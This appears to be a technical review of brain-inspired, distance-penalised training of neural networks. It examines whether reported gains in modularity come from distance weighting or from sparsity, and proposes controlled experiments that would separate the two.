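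Two of the arms have trainable positions and differ only in the penalty. One applies a uniform L1 penalty to the recurrent weights, and the other multiplies each weight's penalty by its connection's length divided by the mean length. Dividing by the mean keeps the average strength the same in both arms, which removes the main ambiguity in the BIMT table. The penalty also doesn't act on the positions, so the network can't reduce it by moving all its neurons closer together.

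Mészáros and colleagues ran 20 seeds at each penalty strength λ and found that stronger penalties lowered accuracy and raised sparsity. They plot accuracy and sparsity separately against λ and draw no conclusion about which penalty loses less accuracy at equal sparsity. Comparing accuracies at each λ wouldn't show this, because two penalties with the same λ and equal average strength can still remove different numbers of weights.

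As λ increased, modularity kept rising under the length-weighted penalty but peaked before the strongest setting under uniform L1. At the strongest setting, removing all of the uniform L1 network's recurrent connections left its accuracy unchanged, so its modularity score there measures connections that don't contribute to the task. Comparing the two penalties at that setting would overstate the benefit of the distance term. A comparison at moderate strengths is more useful because both networks still depend on their recurrent weights.

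No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested both penalties across a range of strengths on a substantially larger model. The accuracy lost to distance weighting could well change with model size. A wider layer has more neurons near any given position, so short connections are more likely to be enough for a useful function, but a task that draws on many distant inputs would still need long ones.

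## Whether the comparisons hold sparsity equal

If BIMT's networks are sparser than the L1 networks, their extra modules could come from the sparsity. Liu and colleagues don't report how many weights each network kept, and setting A = 0 for L1 could easily have made the L1 networks less sparse.

### What setting A = 0 does to the penalty

The size of the mismatch follows from the layout. If neurons are spread evenly over a width A, the average horizontal distance from a neuron at position x to the neurons in the next layer is (x² + (A − x)²)/2A. Averaging over all x gives A/3, so the mean connection length is y∗ + A/3, compared with y∗ when A = 0.

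| Tasks | A | y∗ | Mean length | Length at A = 0 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas | 2 | 0.1 | 0.767 | 0.1 | 7.7 |
| Modular addition, permutation group, in-context regression | 2 | 0.5 | 1.167 | 0.5 | 2.3 |

The MNIST network doesn't fit either row because Liu and colleagues place it in three dimensions. If each layer fills a square of side 2 and a connection's length is the sum of its distances along the three axes, the mean length is 1.83 and the ratio is 3.7.

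These ratios describe the start of training, when the size of a weight doesn't yet depend on its position. As BIMT shortens the wiring, its penalty per unit of weight falls. If the surviving connections on a formula task had an average horizontal distance of 0.2, their mean length would be 0.3, still three times the length in the L1 arm. The mismatch affects only the weights, since the penalty on biases is y∗ in both arms.

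All of this assumes that both arms used the same λ. It is unknown whether Liu and colleagues retuned λ for L1, because KindXiaoming's code repository lists no notebook for the L1 results in the paper's two tables.

The losses are weak, mixed evidence about how strong the L1 penalty was. L1 hardly raised the loss on several tasks, which suggests a weak penalty, but on the formulas with independent parts it raised the loss by about half, slightly more than BIMT did.

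The mismatch also isn't largest on the tasks where L1 falls furthest short. At equal λ, the L1 penalty would be weakest relative to BIMT's on the formulas, yet L1 reached about three-quarters or more of BIMT's rise in Q there. On the permutation group, where the ratio is only 2.3, it reached about half. This is weak evidence because the tasks differ in many other ways, but it suggests that a weak penalty isn't the only reason L1 did worse on the permutation group.

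### How many weights each penalty would remove

A simple model shows how much the mismatch could matter. Suppose weight sizes would follow an exponential distribution without a penalty, so small weights are more common than large ones. Each penalty removes the weights whose size is below the cut-off λd. λ is set so that the average cut-off under the length-weighted penalty equals the average weight size. The table gives the share of weights that survive.

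| Penalty | Surviving weights, y∗ = 0.1 | Surviving weights, y∗ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Length-weighted | 43% | 40% |
| Uniform, same λ with A = 0 | 88% | 65% |
| Uniform, raised to the same average strength | 37% | 37% |

With the formula settings, uniform L1 keeps twice as many weights as the length-weighted penalty at the same λ. The weights in this model contain no modules, so the whole difference comes from penalty strength.

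Dividing each length by the mean, as Mészáros and colleagues do, matches the average strength of the penalties. This removes most of the difference in sparsity but overcorrects, leaving the L1 network slightly sparser, because part of the length-weighted penalty falls on long connections whose weights would have disappeared under a weaker penalty. Swaps change the percentages again because they move large weights to short connections, where the cut-off is low. To make sparsity equal, an experimenter has to count the surviving weights in the trained networks and adjust λ until the counts agree.

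### Why a higher Q doesn't settle the question

Software searches for the grouping with the highest modularity (Q), so even a graph with no modules can score well by chance. These chance scores rise as the graph gets sparser.

In *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral show this for random graphs, in which every pair of nodes has the same chance of a connection. One of their examples has 200 nodes with an average of four connections each, or 400 in all. If we divide the nodes into seven equal groups at random, each group contains about 8 connections. But there are so many possible divisions that one typically has about 36 inside each group. Its Q is 7 × 36/400 − 1/7, or 0.49, although nothing in the graph's construction favours any group.

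They fitted a formula to such graphs. For N nodes, and with the mean degree defined as the average number of connections per node, it is

Q ≈ (1 − 2/√N) · (2 / mean degree)^(2/3)

Reichardt and Bornholdt, in *Partitioning and modularity of graphs with arbitrary degree distribution*, derived a different one, which also covers graphs whose nodes have unequal numbers of connections:

Q ≈ 0.97 · (mean of √degree) / (mean degree)

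If all the nodes have similar degrees, this is about 0.97 divided by the square root of the mean degree. For a graph of 200 nodes, reducing the mean degree from 16 to 4 raises Q a great deal under both formulas:

| Mean degree | Random graph, Guimerà and colleagues | Random graph, Reichardt and Bornholdt | Each node joined to its nearest neighbours on a ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
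| 4 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.83 |

Removing three-quarters of the connections multiplies Q by 2.5 under the first formula and by 2 under the second. *Modularity of Erdős-Rényi random graphs* (2018) proved that the second formula's square-root rate is correct up to a constant factor, which rules out the two-thirds power in the first. Under either formula, a network can double its Q by becoming sparser without becoming better organised.

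This effect is large enough to matter for the published scores. On the permutation group, BIMT's Q is about 1.7 times L1's. Under the square-root rule, a random graph's Q would rise by the same proportion if it lost about two-thirds of its connections. Trained networks have layers and unequal weights, so the rule gives only a rough estimate. But without a count of the surviving weights, nobody can tell how much of BIMT's largest gain in Q comes from sparsity.

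Counting groups instead of computing Q has the same problem, because *Statistical Mechanics of Community Detection* reports that the best grouping of a sparse random graph tends to have more groups as the mean degree falls.

Matching the number of connections isn't quite enough, either, because the expected Q also depends on how they are distributed among neurons. In a random network where every neuron has four connections, the expected Q is 0.49. If half the neurons have no connections and the rest have eight each, the mean degree is still 4, but the mean of √degree is 1.41 and the expected Q falls to 0.34. Penalties often leave many neurons unconnected, and uniform and length-weighted penalties may leave different numbers of them. Each trained network therefore needs its own random baseline. *When are networks truly modular?* makes the same recommendation in general terms, and compares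 a network's score with that of random graphs before calling it modular. The shuffled copies that Filan and colleagues used provide such a baseline.

### Locality can raise Q without producing distinct modules

The last column of the table shows a different problem, which is that a network can have a high Q without having natural boundaries. Guimerà and colleagues also calculated Q for regular lattices, including a ring in which each node connects only to its nearest neighbours. With 200 nodes and a mean degree of 4, the ring has a Q of about 0.83, far above the random graph's. But every stretch of the ring looks the same, so rotating all the group boundaries by one node gives an equally good grouping.

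A length-weighted penalty favours short connections, so it pushes a network towards something like a lattice. If BIMT had a higher Q than L1 at equal sparsity, this would be good evidence that the distance weighting changes the learned wiring. It would not show that the network had divided its task into parts, because a smooth chain of local connections also has a high Q.

The formulas with independent parts show that a network's Q may not reflect the structure of its task, which here has two parts. Dividing a network into two groups can't give a Q above 0.5, even if the groups are completely separate. But the average Q was 0.512 with L1 and 0.581 with BIMT, so the software must have divided at least some of these networks into three or more groups. BIMT's entire lead over L1 on this task is above the highest Q that the two correct modules could reach. The extra groups may correspond to real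 steps in the calculation, or they may just be easy to separate because each half is sparse.

### Structural modules that do not specialise

*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) tested whether neurons that form a module in the wiring also do a separate job, by building the modules in advance and checking what they learned.

The recurrent networks trained in this study had two modules of 25 neurons each. Each module was fully connected internally, but only a fraction p of the possible connections between the modules existed. Each module saw one handwritten digit. The network had to report one of the two digits, and which one depended on whether the digits were both odd, both even or mixed. The task is well suited to specialisation because each module can recognise its own digit and only needs to tell the other module whether it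 is odd or even.

For this design, Q has a simple formula:

Q = (1 − p) / 2(1 + p)

Q is 0 when every possible connection between the modules exists and 0.5 when none does. At a Q of 0.4, about 11% of the possible connections between the modules exist, or roughly 69 of 625 in each direction.

Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways. They trained a small extra network to read each digit from a module's activity. They removed one module and measured how much worse such a network performed. They also held one digit fixed, varied the other, and measured how similar a module's activity remained. Specialisation was weak on all three measures even when Q was above 0.4, and rose sharply only near the maximum of 0.5. So a high Q doesn't guarantee that modules do different jobs, even when each module has its own input.

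Specialisation became stronger when resources were scarce. When the modules had separate inputs, specialisation depended most on the number of connections between them. When both modules received both digits, it depended most on module size, and it appeared when one module was too small to recognise both digits by itself. The modules specialised much less if the two digits were often the same, because one digit then carried a lot of information about the other.

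These results are a reason to test functional modularity directly in BIMT networks instead of inferring it from Q. They also show that functional measures need the same control for sparsity, because having fewer connections can increase specialisation even when connections have no length, as in this experiment. A length-weighted network that specialises more than an L1 network may do so only because it has fewer connections. Béna and Goodman's modules were recurrent and fixed in advance, so the exact thresholds may not carry over to networks that form their own modules.

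### Circuits in five MNIST networks

Nainani also measured the sparsity of circuits in the five MNIST networks, one for each training regime, to test whether BIMT helps a program find circuits automatically. The program looked for a circuit that detects circles and another that detects straight lines.

The search used activation patching, which works as follows for circles:

1. Give the network a clean image that contains a circle, such as an 8, and a corrupted image that resembles it but has no complete circle, such as a 3.
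2. Record every neuron's activation on the clean image.
3. Run the corrupted image again, but replace one neuron's activation with its value from the clean run.
4. Measure how far the network's output scores, or logits, still are from those for the clean image. If replacing the activation closes much of the gap, the neuron matters for circles.
5. Repeat this for every neuron and keep the best k neurons in each layer as the circuit.

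Nainani also paired 5 with 6 for circles and used pairs such as 4 and 9 for straight lines. The table gives each circuit's logit difference and sparsity. The logit difference is the gap between the circuit's outputs and those of the full network, so lower is better. Sparsity is the share of possible connections that the circuit lacks.

| Training regime | Circles, logit difference | Circles, sparsity | Lines, logit difference | Lines, sparsity |
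|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIMT | 1.27 ± 0.18 | 0.986 | 1.33 ± 0.30 | 0.984 |
| L1 + local | 1.80 ± 0.29 | 0.982 | 1.47 ± 0.32 | 0.981 |
| L1 + swap | 1.95 ± 0.28 | 0.963 | 1.69 ± 0.38 | 0.958 |
| L1 | 2.34 ± 0.49 | 0.955 | 1.38 ± 0.27 | 0.956 |
| No penalty | 8.94 ± 1.98 | 0.864 | 7.12 ± 1.59 | 0.864 |

Nainani concludes that BIMT outperforms the other regimes on every measure. The averages support this, but plain L1 accounts for most of the improvement over no penalty. L1 achieves 86% of BIMT's reduction in logit difference on circles and 99% on lines. The intervals of the four penalised networks all overlap on lines, while BIMT's interval lies just below the others on circles.

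The comparison doesn't hold sparsity equal. The two networks with distance in the loss keep far fewer connections than the two without it, even though the sparsities sound similar. BIMT's circle circuit keeps 1.4% of the possible connections and the L1 + local circuit keeps 1.8%. Without distance in the loss, the L1 + swap circuit keeps 3.7% and the L1 circuit keeps 4.5%, more than three times as many as BIMT's.

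Either of two explanations fits this pattern. Distance weighting may make a network sparser by letting it perform the same task with fewer connections. Or the penalty may have been stronger in the two arms with distance weighting, since Nainani used the default settings from Liu and colleagues' code and doesn't mention retuning λ. If λ was the same in all four arms, the average penalty at the start of training was perhaps 3.7 times stronger with distance weighting.

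BIMT's circle circuit is sparser than the L1 circuit and has a smaller logit difference from its full network, but BIMT could still be just a stronger penalty. Although removing more weights usually makes a network less accurate, this logit difference compares a circuit with its own network. It can fall as the network gets sparser, because a few neurons then account for most of the output. Adding L1 to the unpenalised network improved both measures, so a stronger L1 penalty might have improved both again.

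The unpenalised network's two circuits have the same sparsity, 0.864, even though they perform different subtasks. This is probably because the search keeps a fixed number of neurons, and in a dense network those neurons keep all their connections to one another. If so, selecting neurons removes about 86% of the connections in every arm, and any further sparsity was already in the network before the search began. Among the selected neurons, BIMT's circle circuit would then have about 10% of the possible connections and the L1 circuit about 33%. Nainani similarly notes that sparser networks give sparser circuits.

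### How much two equivalent networks differ

Nainani's intervals come from 50 samples of 500 images each, so they leave out the variation between random seeds.

L1 and L1 + swap should be equivalent, so the gap between them gives a rough idea of that variation. On circles, their sparsities are 0.955 ± 0.0003 and 0.963 ± 0.001. The gap is many times wider than the intervals, so the intervals greatly understate the uncertainty in comparing training methods.

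| Measure | Gap between L1 and L1 + swap | BIMT's lead over L1 |
|---|---|---|
| Circles, logit difference | 0.39 | 1.07 |
| Circles, sparsity | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Circles, discovery time | 0.5 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
| Lines, logit difference | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Lines, sparsity | 0.003 | 0.028 |
| Lines, discovery time | 0.8 seconds | 1.5 seconds |

The sparsity lead is four times the gap on circles and about eleven times the gap on lines, so it is probably real. The lead in logit difference is nearly three times the gap on circles, which is suggestive, but well below the gap on lines. These comparisons are only a rough guide, because a single pair of networks can't show how large chance differences usually are. Training several seeds per regime would give a proper estimate.

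The discovery times don't support the claim that BIMT usefully speeds up the search. On circles, all five searches took between 93.8 and 95.4 seconds, a range of under 2%. On lines, the range was just under 3%. Nainani attributes BIMT's faster times to a smaller search space, but the search tries every neuron, and all the networks presumably have the same number of neurons. Nainani also found that BIMT took 1.7% longer than L1 to classify 500,000 images (65.77 seconds against 64.65). Coordinates aren't used after training, so that difference is probably due to timing conditions, and the differences in discovery time may be too.

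The regimes with swaps needed almost 1.5 times as much memory as the others. The swap step was the main cause, although Nainani had expected stored coordinates to increase memory use. Swaps also made training much slower, while computing distances did not. A designer who wants the sparsity of the networks with distance in the loss could therefore get most of it from L1 + local, without using swaps.

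Sparser circuits aren't necessarily easier to understand. Nainani warns that neurons in a very sparse network may each have to serve several unrelated functions, which would make even a small circuit hard to interpret. This is another way structural modularity could increase without functional modularity.

### Controls that would separate the causes

Liu and colleagues call for work that disentangles sparsity from modularity and for a "rigorous definition of task modularity". Four controls would mostly separate the causes, and the three views' predictions differ enough for the results to be informative.

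The most important control is to tune λ separately for each penalty until the networks have the same density, or share of surviving weights. The threshold for a surviving weight should be low enough that setting everything below it to zero barely changes the loss. Matching the density of each layer would also help, because two networks with the same total number of surviving weights can distribute them differently across layers. A second comparison, at equal loss, would show which penalty gives the sparser or more modular network.

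Pruning allows a similar comparison without trying many values of λ. The experimenter trains an L1 network, prunes it to the same number of weights as the BIMT network, and retrains both with the pruned weights fixed at zero. Retraining lets the surviving weights recover from the shrinkage each penalty caused. In their preprint, Liu and colleagues matched the number of parameters by pruning on one small task, but without retraining or measuring Q.

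A third control keeps the uneven penalty but removes the geometry. At the start of training, the experimenter shuffles the lengths among the connections between each pair of layers, then keeps them fixed. The penalty has the same average strength and range, but the lengths no longer correspond to any arrangement of neurons in space. With real positions, two neurons that are both close to a third are also fairly close to each other, so the lightly penalized connections form something like a lattice. After shuffling, they form something like a random graph. This can matter a lot, since the ring in the earlier table has a far higher Q than a random graph with the same mean degree.

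Shuffling the neurons' positions instead of the lengths would be useless, because it would only relabel them. The experiment can still include neuron swaps, since exchanging two neurons changes the total penalty even when the lengths are shuffled.

The shuffle also removes the layout's bias towards neurons in the middle of a layer. With A = 2 and y∗ = 0.1, the mean connection length is 0.6 for a neuron in the middle and 1.1 for a neuron at the end, so BIMT penalises the middle neuron's connections less on average. Placing each layer on a circle would avoid this difference, because every neuron's connections would then have the same mean length.

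The fourth control is to place an L1 network's neurons after training, which tests only anatomical modularity and wiring length.

| Control | If sparsity produces the modules | If length weighting changes the network | If coordinates only arrange it |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ tuned to equal density | BIMT's lead in Q disappears | BIMT keeps a higher Q | No lead in Q, but BIMT's modules are easier to see |
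| λ tuned to equal loss | L1 is as sparse and as modular as BIMT | BIMT is sparser or more modular | The networks differ only in layout |
| L1 pruned to the same count | Loss and Q match BIMT's | BIMT has a lower loss or a higher Q | Loss and Q match BIMT's |
| Lengths shuffled among connections | Q matches BIMT's at equal density | Q is lower than BIMT's | Q matches BIMT's, but modules are scattered in space |
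| L1 with placement after training | Layout is about as compact as BIMT's | Wiring stays longer than BIMT's | Wiring and clusters match BIMT's |

The sparsity and arrangement views make similar predictions because both can be true. Sparsity could produce the modules, and coordinates could then arrange them. The main conflict is between these two views and the claim that length weighting changes the network, which the first control tests directly.

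The controls are most useful together. If BIMT kept its lead in Q at equal density but shuffled lengths gave the same lead, the cause would be an uneven penalty, and a designer could get the benefit without giving neurons coordinates. If the lead held under both controls, geometry would be responsible, although the network might still resemble a lattice more than a set of modules. To tell a lattice from modules, the experimenter could disable each group of neurons in turn and check whether the damage is confined to one part of the task. The formulas with independent parts suit this test because the correct division is known.

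A fair test also needs more seeds than the published tests used. In Liu and colleagues' results, Q typically varies by about 0.04 between seeds. If that figure is a standard deviation, the difference between two averages of five seeds has a standard error of about 0.025. Much of BIMT's lead may disappear once the densities match, and a remaining lead of 0.03 would be too small to detect reliably with five seeds. Using twenty seeds for each average would halve the standard error.

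The comparison needs little compute at this scale. Training with uniform L1, BIMT and BIMT with shuffled lengths at six penalty strengths, with twenty seeds per strength, would take 360 runs per task. The pruning and placement controls could reuse the L1 networks. Liu and colleagues report that their experiments usually take minutes on an Apple M1 processor and at most two hours. At ten minutes a run, one task would take 60 hours on a single machine.

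## Recurrent networks trained with and without the distance term

Studies of recurrent networks often train some networks with a uniform L1 penalty and others with a distance-weighted one, each at many penalty strengths, so they can show whether an effect of distance lasts as the penalty grows. The results suggest that distance does change the learned network, most clearly by concentrating the weight on fewer connections. But even with many trained networks, the evidence is hard to interpret because the most widely used penalty multiplies distance by communicability.

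### What communicability adds to the penalty

Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues (2023), in *Spatially embedded recurrent neural networks reveal widespread links*, introduced a recurrent network whose hidden neurons sit at fixed points on a three-dimensional grid. Unlike *Growing Brains*, it has no swap step. The penalty is

λ · Σ |w| · d · c

where d is the straight-line distance between two neurons and c is their communicability, which measures how easily signals pass between them over all possible paths.

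To calculate c, divide each absolute weight by √(s₁s₂), where s₁ and s₂ are the total connection weights of the two neurons. If A is the matrix of these scaled weights and I is the identity matrix, the communicabilities are the entries of

C = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

A covers direct connections, A² covers paths of two steps, and so on, with longer paths counting for much less.

The distance between two neurons stays fixed during training, but their communicability depends on the weights. If we count only direct connections and leave out distance, the penalty is λ · Σ w²/√(s₁s₂). This behaves more like a squared penalty than like L1, because for a given total weight it is lowest when the network spreads that weight evenly over many connections.

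Longer paths between two connected neurons raise the penalty on their connection, and such paths are common inside a module. In the earlier comparison of two separate modules with a single loop, each connection has a communicability of 0.588 in the modules and 0.565 in the loop. The communicability term therefore penalises the modules slightly more than the loop, although the distance term penalises them less.

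Communicability also makes the penalty much weaker at the start of training. In a network of 100 neurons with equal weights between every pair, c is 0.017. If the neurons fill a 5 × 5 × 4 grid with neighbours one unit apart, the average distance is 3.06. The combined penalty is then about a nineteenth as strong as uniform L1 at the same λ. It grows stronger as the network gets sparser, because each remaining connection makes up a larger share of its neurons' total weight.

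A difference between this combined penalty and uniform L1 could therefore come from distance, communicability or penalty strength. Separating these causes requires a group of networks trained with the distance term alone.

### Distance with and without communicability

Sheeran, Ham and colleagues (2024) trained networks for all four arms in *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy*. The last column below assumes equal starting weights and neighbours one unit apart.

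| Arm | Penalty on each recurrent connection | Starting strength relative to L1 at equal λ |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | weight | 1 |
| Distance only | weight × distance | 3.1 |
| Communicability only | weight × communicability | 0.017 |
| Both | weight × distance × communicability | 0.053 |

For each arm, they trained 1,000 ordinary recurrent networks and 100 spiking networks at gradually increasing penalty strengths. Every network had 100 hidden neurons. The ordinary networks received a goal location for 20 time steps and, after a 10-step delay, two possible moves for another 20. The task was to choose the move that led closer to the goal. The spiking networks classified spoken English and German digits from the dataset that Mészáros and colleagues used.

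The reported networks reached over 90% accuracy on the first task and over 45% on the second, where guessing among 20 classes would give 5%. These are minimum thresholds, so accuracy could still differ between the arms, and on the second task it could differ widely.

The clearest effect of distance alone is on the entropy of the weights. Entropy is high when a neuron's connections share its weight equally and low when a few connections have most of it. For example, 100 equal connections give an entropy of 6.6 bits and 10 equal connections give 3.3. The combined penalty gave lower entropy than L1 in both kinds of network, and distance alone gave the lowest entropy of all four arms. Communicability is therefore not needed to lower entropy and may even raise it, as we would expect from a penalty that favours spreading weight evenly.

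Sheeran and colleagues also found that Q was higher with the combined penalty than with L1, for both ordinary and spiking networks, so the effect isn't limited to one task or one type of neuron. But their main comparison of modularity is between these two penalties, which doesn't show how much of the gain comes from distance. Sparsity could also explain some of it, because low entropy means that the network depends on fewer connections, and even a random graph has a higher Q when it is sparser.

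The relation between Q and entropy partly supports this explanation. Among networks with the combined penalty, those with higher Q had lower entropy, but the modular L1 networks had high entropy. Sheeran and colleagues conclude that L1 allows many kinds of modular network, while the spatial penalty restricts training to a much smaller set.

The networks' dynamics also differed. Each eigenvalue of the recurrent weight matrix describes how quickly one pattern of activity grows or fades, and a complex eigenvalue means the pattern also oscillates. With the combined penalty, the largest eigenvalue was smaller than with L1, the sizes of the eigenvalues were more evenly spread, and the eigenvalues became increasingly real as the penalty grew. The smaller maximum could reflect smaller weights, but rescaling all the weights wouldn't turn complex eigenvalues into real ones.

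Sheeran and colleagues suggest that the eigenvalues become real because distance is the same in both directions, which makes the weight matrix more symmetric. For two neurons connected by weights a and b, the eigenvalues are ±√(ab), which are real when the weights have the same sign and imaginary when they have opposite signs. But equal penalty rates in both directions can't be the whole explanation, because uniform L1 has them too. The preference for short connections, which they also mention, is a better explanation, because both connections between two nearby neurons have a low penalty and so are more likely to survive.

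### Matching the average strength as neurons move

The study by Mészáros and colleagues is a cleaner test of distance because it leaves out communicability and divides each distance by the mean distance, which keeps the average penalty equal to that of uniform L1. The networks spread out as the penalty increases. Without the division, a network that doubled in width would also double its penalty, and the experimenters couldn't tell whether its structure changed because of distance or because of the larger penalty.

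The penalties in the two arms match only approximately once training moves weight onto short connections. The distance arm then has a lower penalty per unit of weight than the L1 arm, so a stronger overall penalty can't explain its modularity.

Mészáros and colleagues also trained networks in which neurons have no positions and each connection learns its own signal delay. These networks had a uniform L1 penalty, as did those with positions but no distance penalty, which lets the study separate the effect of having coordinates from the effect of penalising distance. As the penalty grew, Q kept rising only in the networks with the distance penalty, so coordinates alone were not enough to sustain the increase.

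Distance also sets the signal delays in these networks, so moving a neuron changes the function the network computes. A designer can rearrange the neurons of an ordinary L1 network after training, but can do so here only if the delays stay the same. The delays also stop the neurons from collapsing into one place, which Mészáros and colleagues expect would happen if neurons could move and distance affected only the penalty.

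Entropy again fell furthest in the arm with the distance penalty, which agrees with the result of Sheeran and colleagues and confirms that communicability isn't necessary for this effect. Entropy rose under strong penalties in the other two arms, where the networks stopped using their recurrent connections at the strongest setting. If training has pushed every recurrent weight close to zero, the remaining values may be similar in size, which would make entropy high because it ignores overall scale. This could also explain some of the modular, high-entropy L1 networks in the earlier study, particularly the spiking ones.

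Uniform L1 raised clustering more than penalising distance did. Clustering measures how often three neurons are all connected to one another. Mészáros and colleagues used a weighted version, which takes the cube root of the product of the three weights, and compared it with the value for randomly shuffled weights. In both arms with uniform L1, clustering rose quickly and then levelled off.

This result is surprising because two neurons that are each close to a third are usually fairly close to each other, so short connections should form triangles easily. A distance penalty therefore doesn't strengthen every kind of local structure. Many small triangles can overlap without dividing a network into separate groups, so high clustering and high Q can appear in different networks. Mészáros and colleagues note that some brain-like hardware relies on clustered connections, and for such hardware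 uniform L1 may be the better choice.

### Do the particular positions matter?

If distance helps, a designer also has to decide where the neurons should go. Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases*, compared an artificial grid with the measured positions of neurons in a mouse's visual cortex. Their main experiment used 312 neurons and 20 runs per arm, on three tasks:

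- The choice task was the same as that of Sheeran and colleagues.
- The motion task required the network to identify the dominant direction in noisy evidence. One of its five evidence levels was pure noise, so the best possible accuracy was about 90% if all levels were equally common.
- The go/no-go task required the network to remember whether to respond.

The table gives the mean accuracy of the arms with ordinary random starting weights. The second column is an estimate of the penalty's starting strength, assuming that grid neighbours are one unit apart and that the real positions fill the space evenly. Shakiba and colleagues rescaled the real positions to run from 0 to 1 along each axis.

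| Penalty | Strength relative to L1 | Choice | Motion | Go/no-go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform L1 | 1 | 0.625 | about 0.50 | about 0.50 |
| Grid distance | 6.5 | 0.628 | about 0.50 | about 0.50 |
| Real distance | 0.7 | 0.787 | about 0.50 | about 0.50 |
| Grid distance × communicability | 0.05 | 0.624 | about 0.50 | about 0.50 |
| Real distance × communicability | 0.005 | 0.628 | 0.812 | 0.939 |

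Shakiba and colleagues conclude that real positions give a robust improvement. However, they used λ = 0.3 in every arm, so penalty strength could also explain the result. The only network that learned the motion and go/no-go tasks had by far the weakest penalty. The uniform L1 networks reached only 62.5% on the choice task, while Sheeran and colleagues' L1 networks could exceed 90%. This suggests that λ = 0.3 was too strong for a fair L1 baseline.

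Penalty strength doesn't explain all the differences between the arms. On the choice task, the arm with real distance and no communicability did best, although its penalty was much stronger than in the two arms with communicability. It also had a higher mean than the arm with grid distance in two smaller sets of mouse neurons. In the main set, however, the difference between real and grid positions was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

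Real positions made no significant difference once Shakiba and colleagues derived the networks' starting weights from how the mouse's neurons fired together. Networks on the grid then scored 0.963, 0.862 and 0.927 on the three tasks, and networks with real positions scored 0.985, 0.880 and 0.951. Both sets of networks also had a term that made the distribution of communicabilities resemble the mouse's. The starting weights produced the largest gains in the study, and they worked about as well when the researchers permuted them so that they no longer matched the neurons' positions.

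With random starting weights, the experiment couldn't have shown that a particular neuron belongs in a particular place. Every hidden neuron can receive every input and affect every output, so exchanging the positions of two neurons only relabels the network. The real positions and the grid differ only in the overall set of distances and their scale.

Shakiba and colleagues kept only the strongest 10% of the weights in each network before calculating modularity (Q), which is an unusual strength of their results. All the graphs therefore had the same number of connections, about 31 per neuron. Three arms that combined real distance with communicability had a Q of about 0.4 to 0.5. Many of the other arms were near 0.1, no higher than the 0.14 to 0.17 expected for a random graph of this size and density. This is good evidence that the combined penalty can produce more modularity than sparsity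 alone.

The comparison is weaker evidence that distance alone can't raise Q. At the start of training, the penalty was more than a hundred times stronger without communicability than with it. If the stronger penalty left fewer than 10% of the weights at a meaningful size, the graph would include connections chosen from near-zero noise, which would lower Q. Repeating the comparison with the penalty strength λ tuned separately for each arm would show whether communicability is necessary.

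A neuron's position can matter when neurons have different access to the inputs and outputs. Beyh, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology*, matched 100 hidden neurons to regions of the human brain's left hemisphere. Inputs entered only through 14 visual regions, and outputs came only from 27 regions of another brain network, so swapping two neurons could change more than their labels. The penalty was a form of L2 that favours weights that decrease with distance, so the study has no L1 arm.

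Beyh and colleagues compared the true brain layout with 200 permuted layouts that kept its spatial smoothness, retraining a network with each layout. They measured how well each network's activity predicted brain scans of people doing a memory task. The networks with the true layout scored 5.54 standard deviations above a random baseline on average, compared with 3.42 for the permuted layouts, and none of the permuted layouts matched the true one. So the exact positions affect how closely a network resembles a human brain, but this doesn't show that they make a network more accurate or modular.

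The spatial penalty sped up learning. Among networks with the same limits on inputs and outputs, those with the penalty took an average of 11,729 training epochs to reach stable performance, compared with 21,150 for those without it. Final accuracy was similar, at 75.9% with the penalty and 74.3% without. Networks without either restriction learned faster, in 4,019 epochs, and reached 92.0%. The penalty partly offset the effect of the input and output limits, which an ordinary machine-learning designer would have no reason to impose.

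### Measures that reward short connections by definition

Q, clustering, entropy and eigenvalues depend only on the weights, so a distance penalty has no automatic advantage on them. Findings on these measures concern graph structure in general, although Q and entropy still need a control for sparsity. By contrast, training with a distance penalty directly improves measures that use the distances themselves.

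Wiring efficiency is the clearest example. Mészáros and colleagues multiply each connection's weight by its length and add up the results. They then measure where this total falls between the lowest and highest possible for the same weights and lengths. Suppose three connections have weights of 3, 2 and 1, and the available lengths are 1, 2 and 3. Matching larger weights with shorter lengths gives the lowest total, 10, and matching them with longer lengths gives the highest, 14. A network with a total of 11 is a quarter of the way from best to worst, so its efficiency is 0.75.

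The total in this measure is the distance penalty up to a constant factor. Mészáros and colleagues found particularly high efficiency in the distance arm, which confirms that training reduced the quantity it penalized. This would matter to someone building hardware, but it isn't independent evidence that the network has a better structure. They also found that networks with learned positions were more efficiently wired than those without, even under uniform L1. That finding is more informative because no penalty on length produced it.

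They also trained networks without any penalty, removed the longest 5% to 30% of connections, and recalculated Q, ignoring the sizes of the remaining weights. Q rose more in networks with positions than in those without. But removing the longest connections between points on a plane leaves mostly connections between neighbours, which raises Q even if the points are random and the network has learned nothing. Removing long connections also reduced accuracy less when the neurons had learned positions, which is better evidence that training made the networks local.

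The correlation between weight and distance also follows from the penalty, but its change during training does not. In an example network from Sheeran and colleagues, the correlation weakened from −0.427 halfway through training to −0.284 at the end. Beyh and colleagues found a similar reversal with a different penalty. The weights quickly came to match the brain's distances, then moved partly away from them as the network learned the task, and some long connections grew. In both cases, learning the task seems to have restored some of the long connections that the distance term had discouraged.
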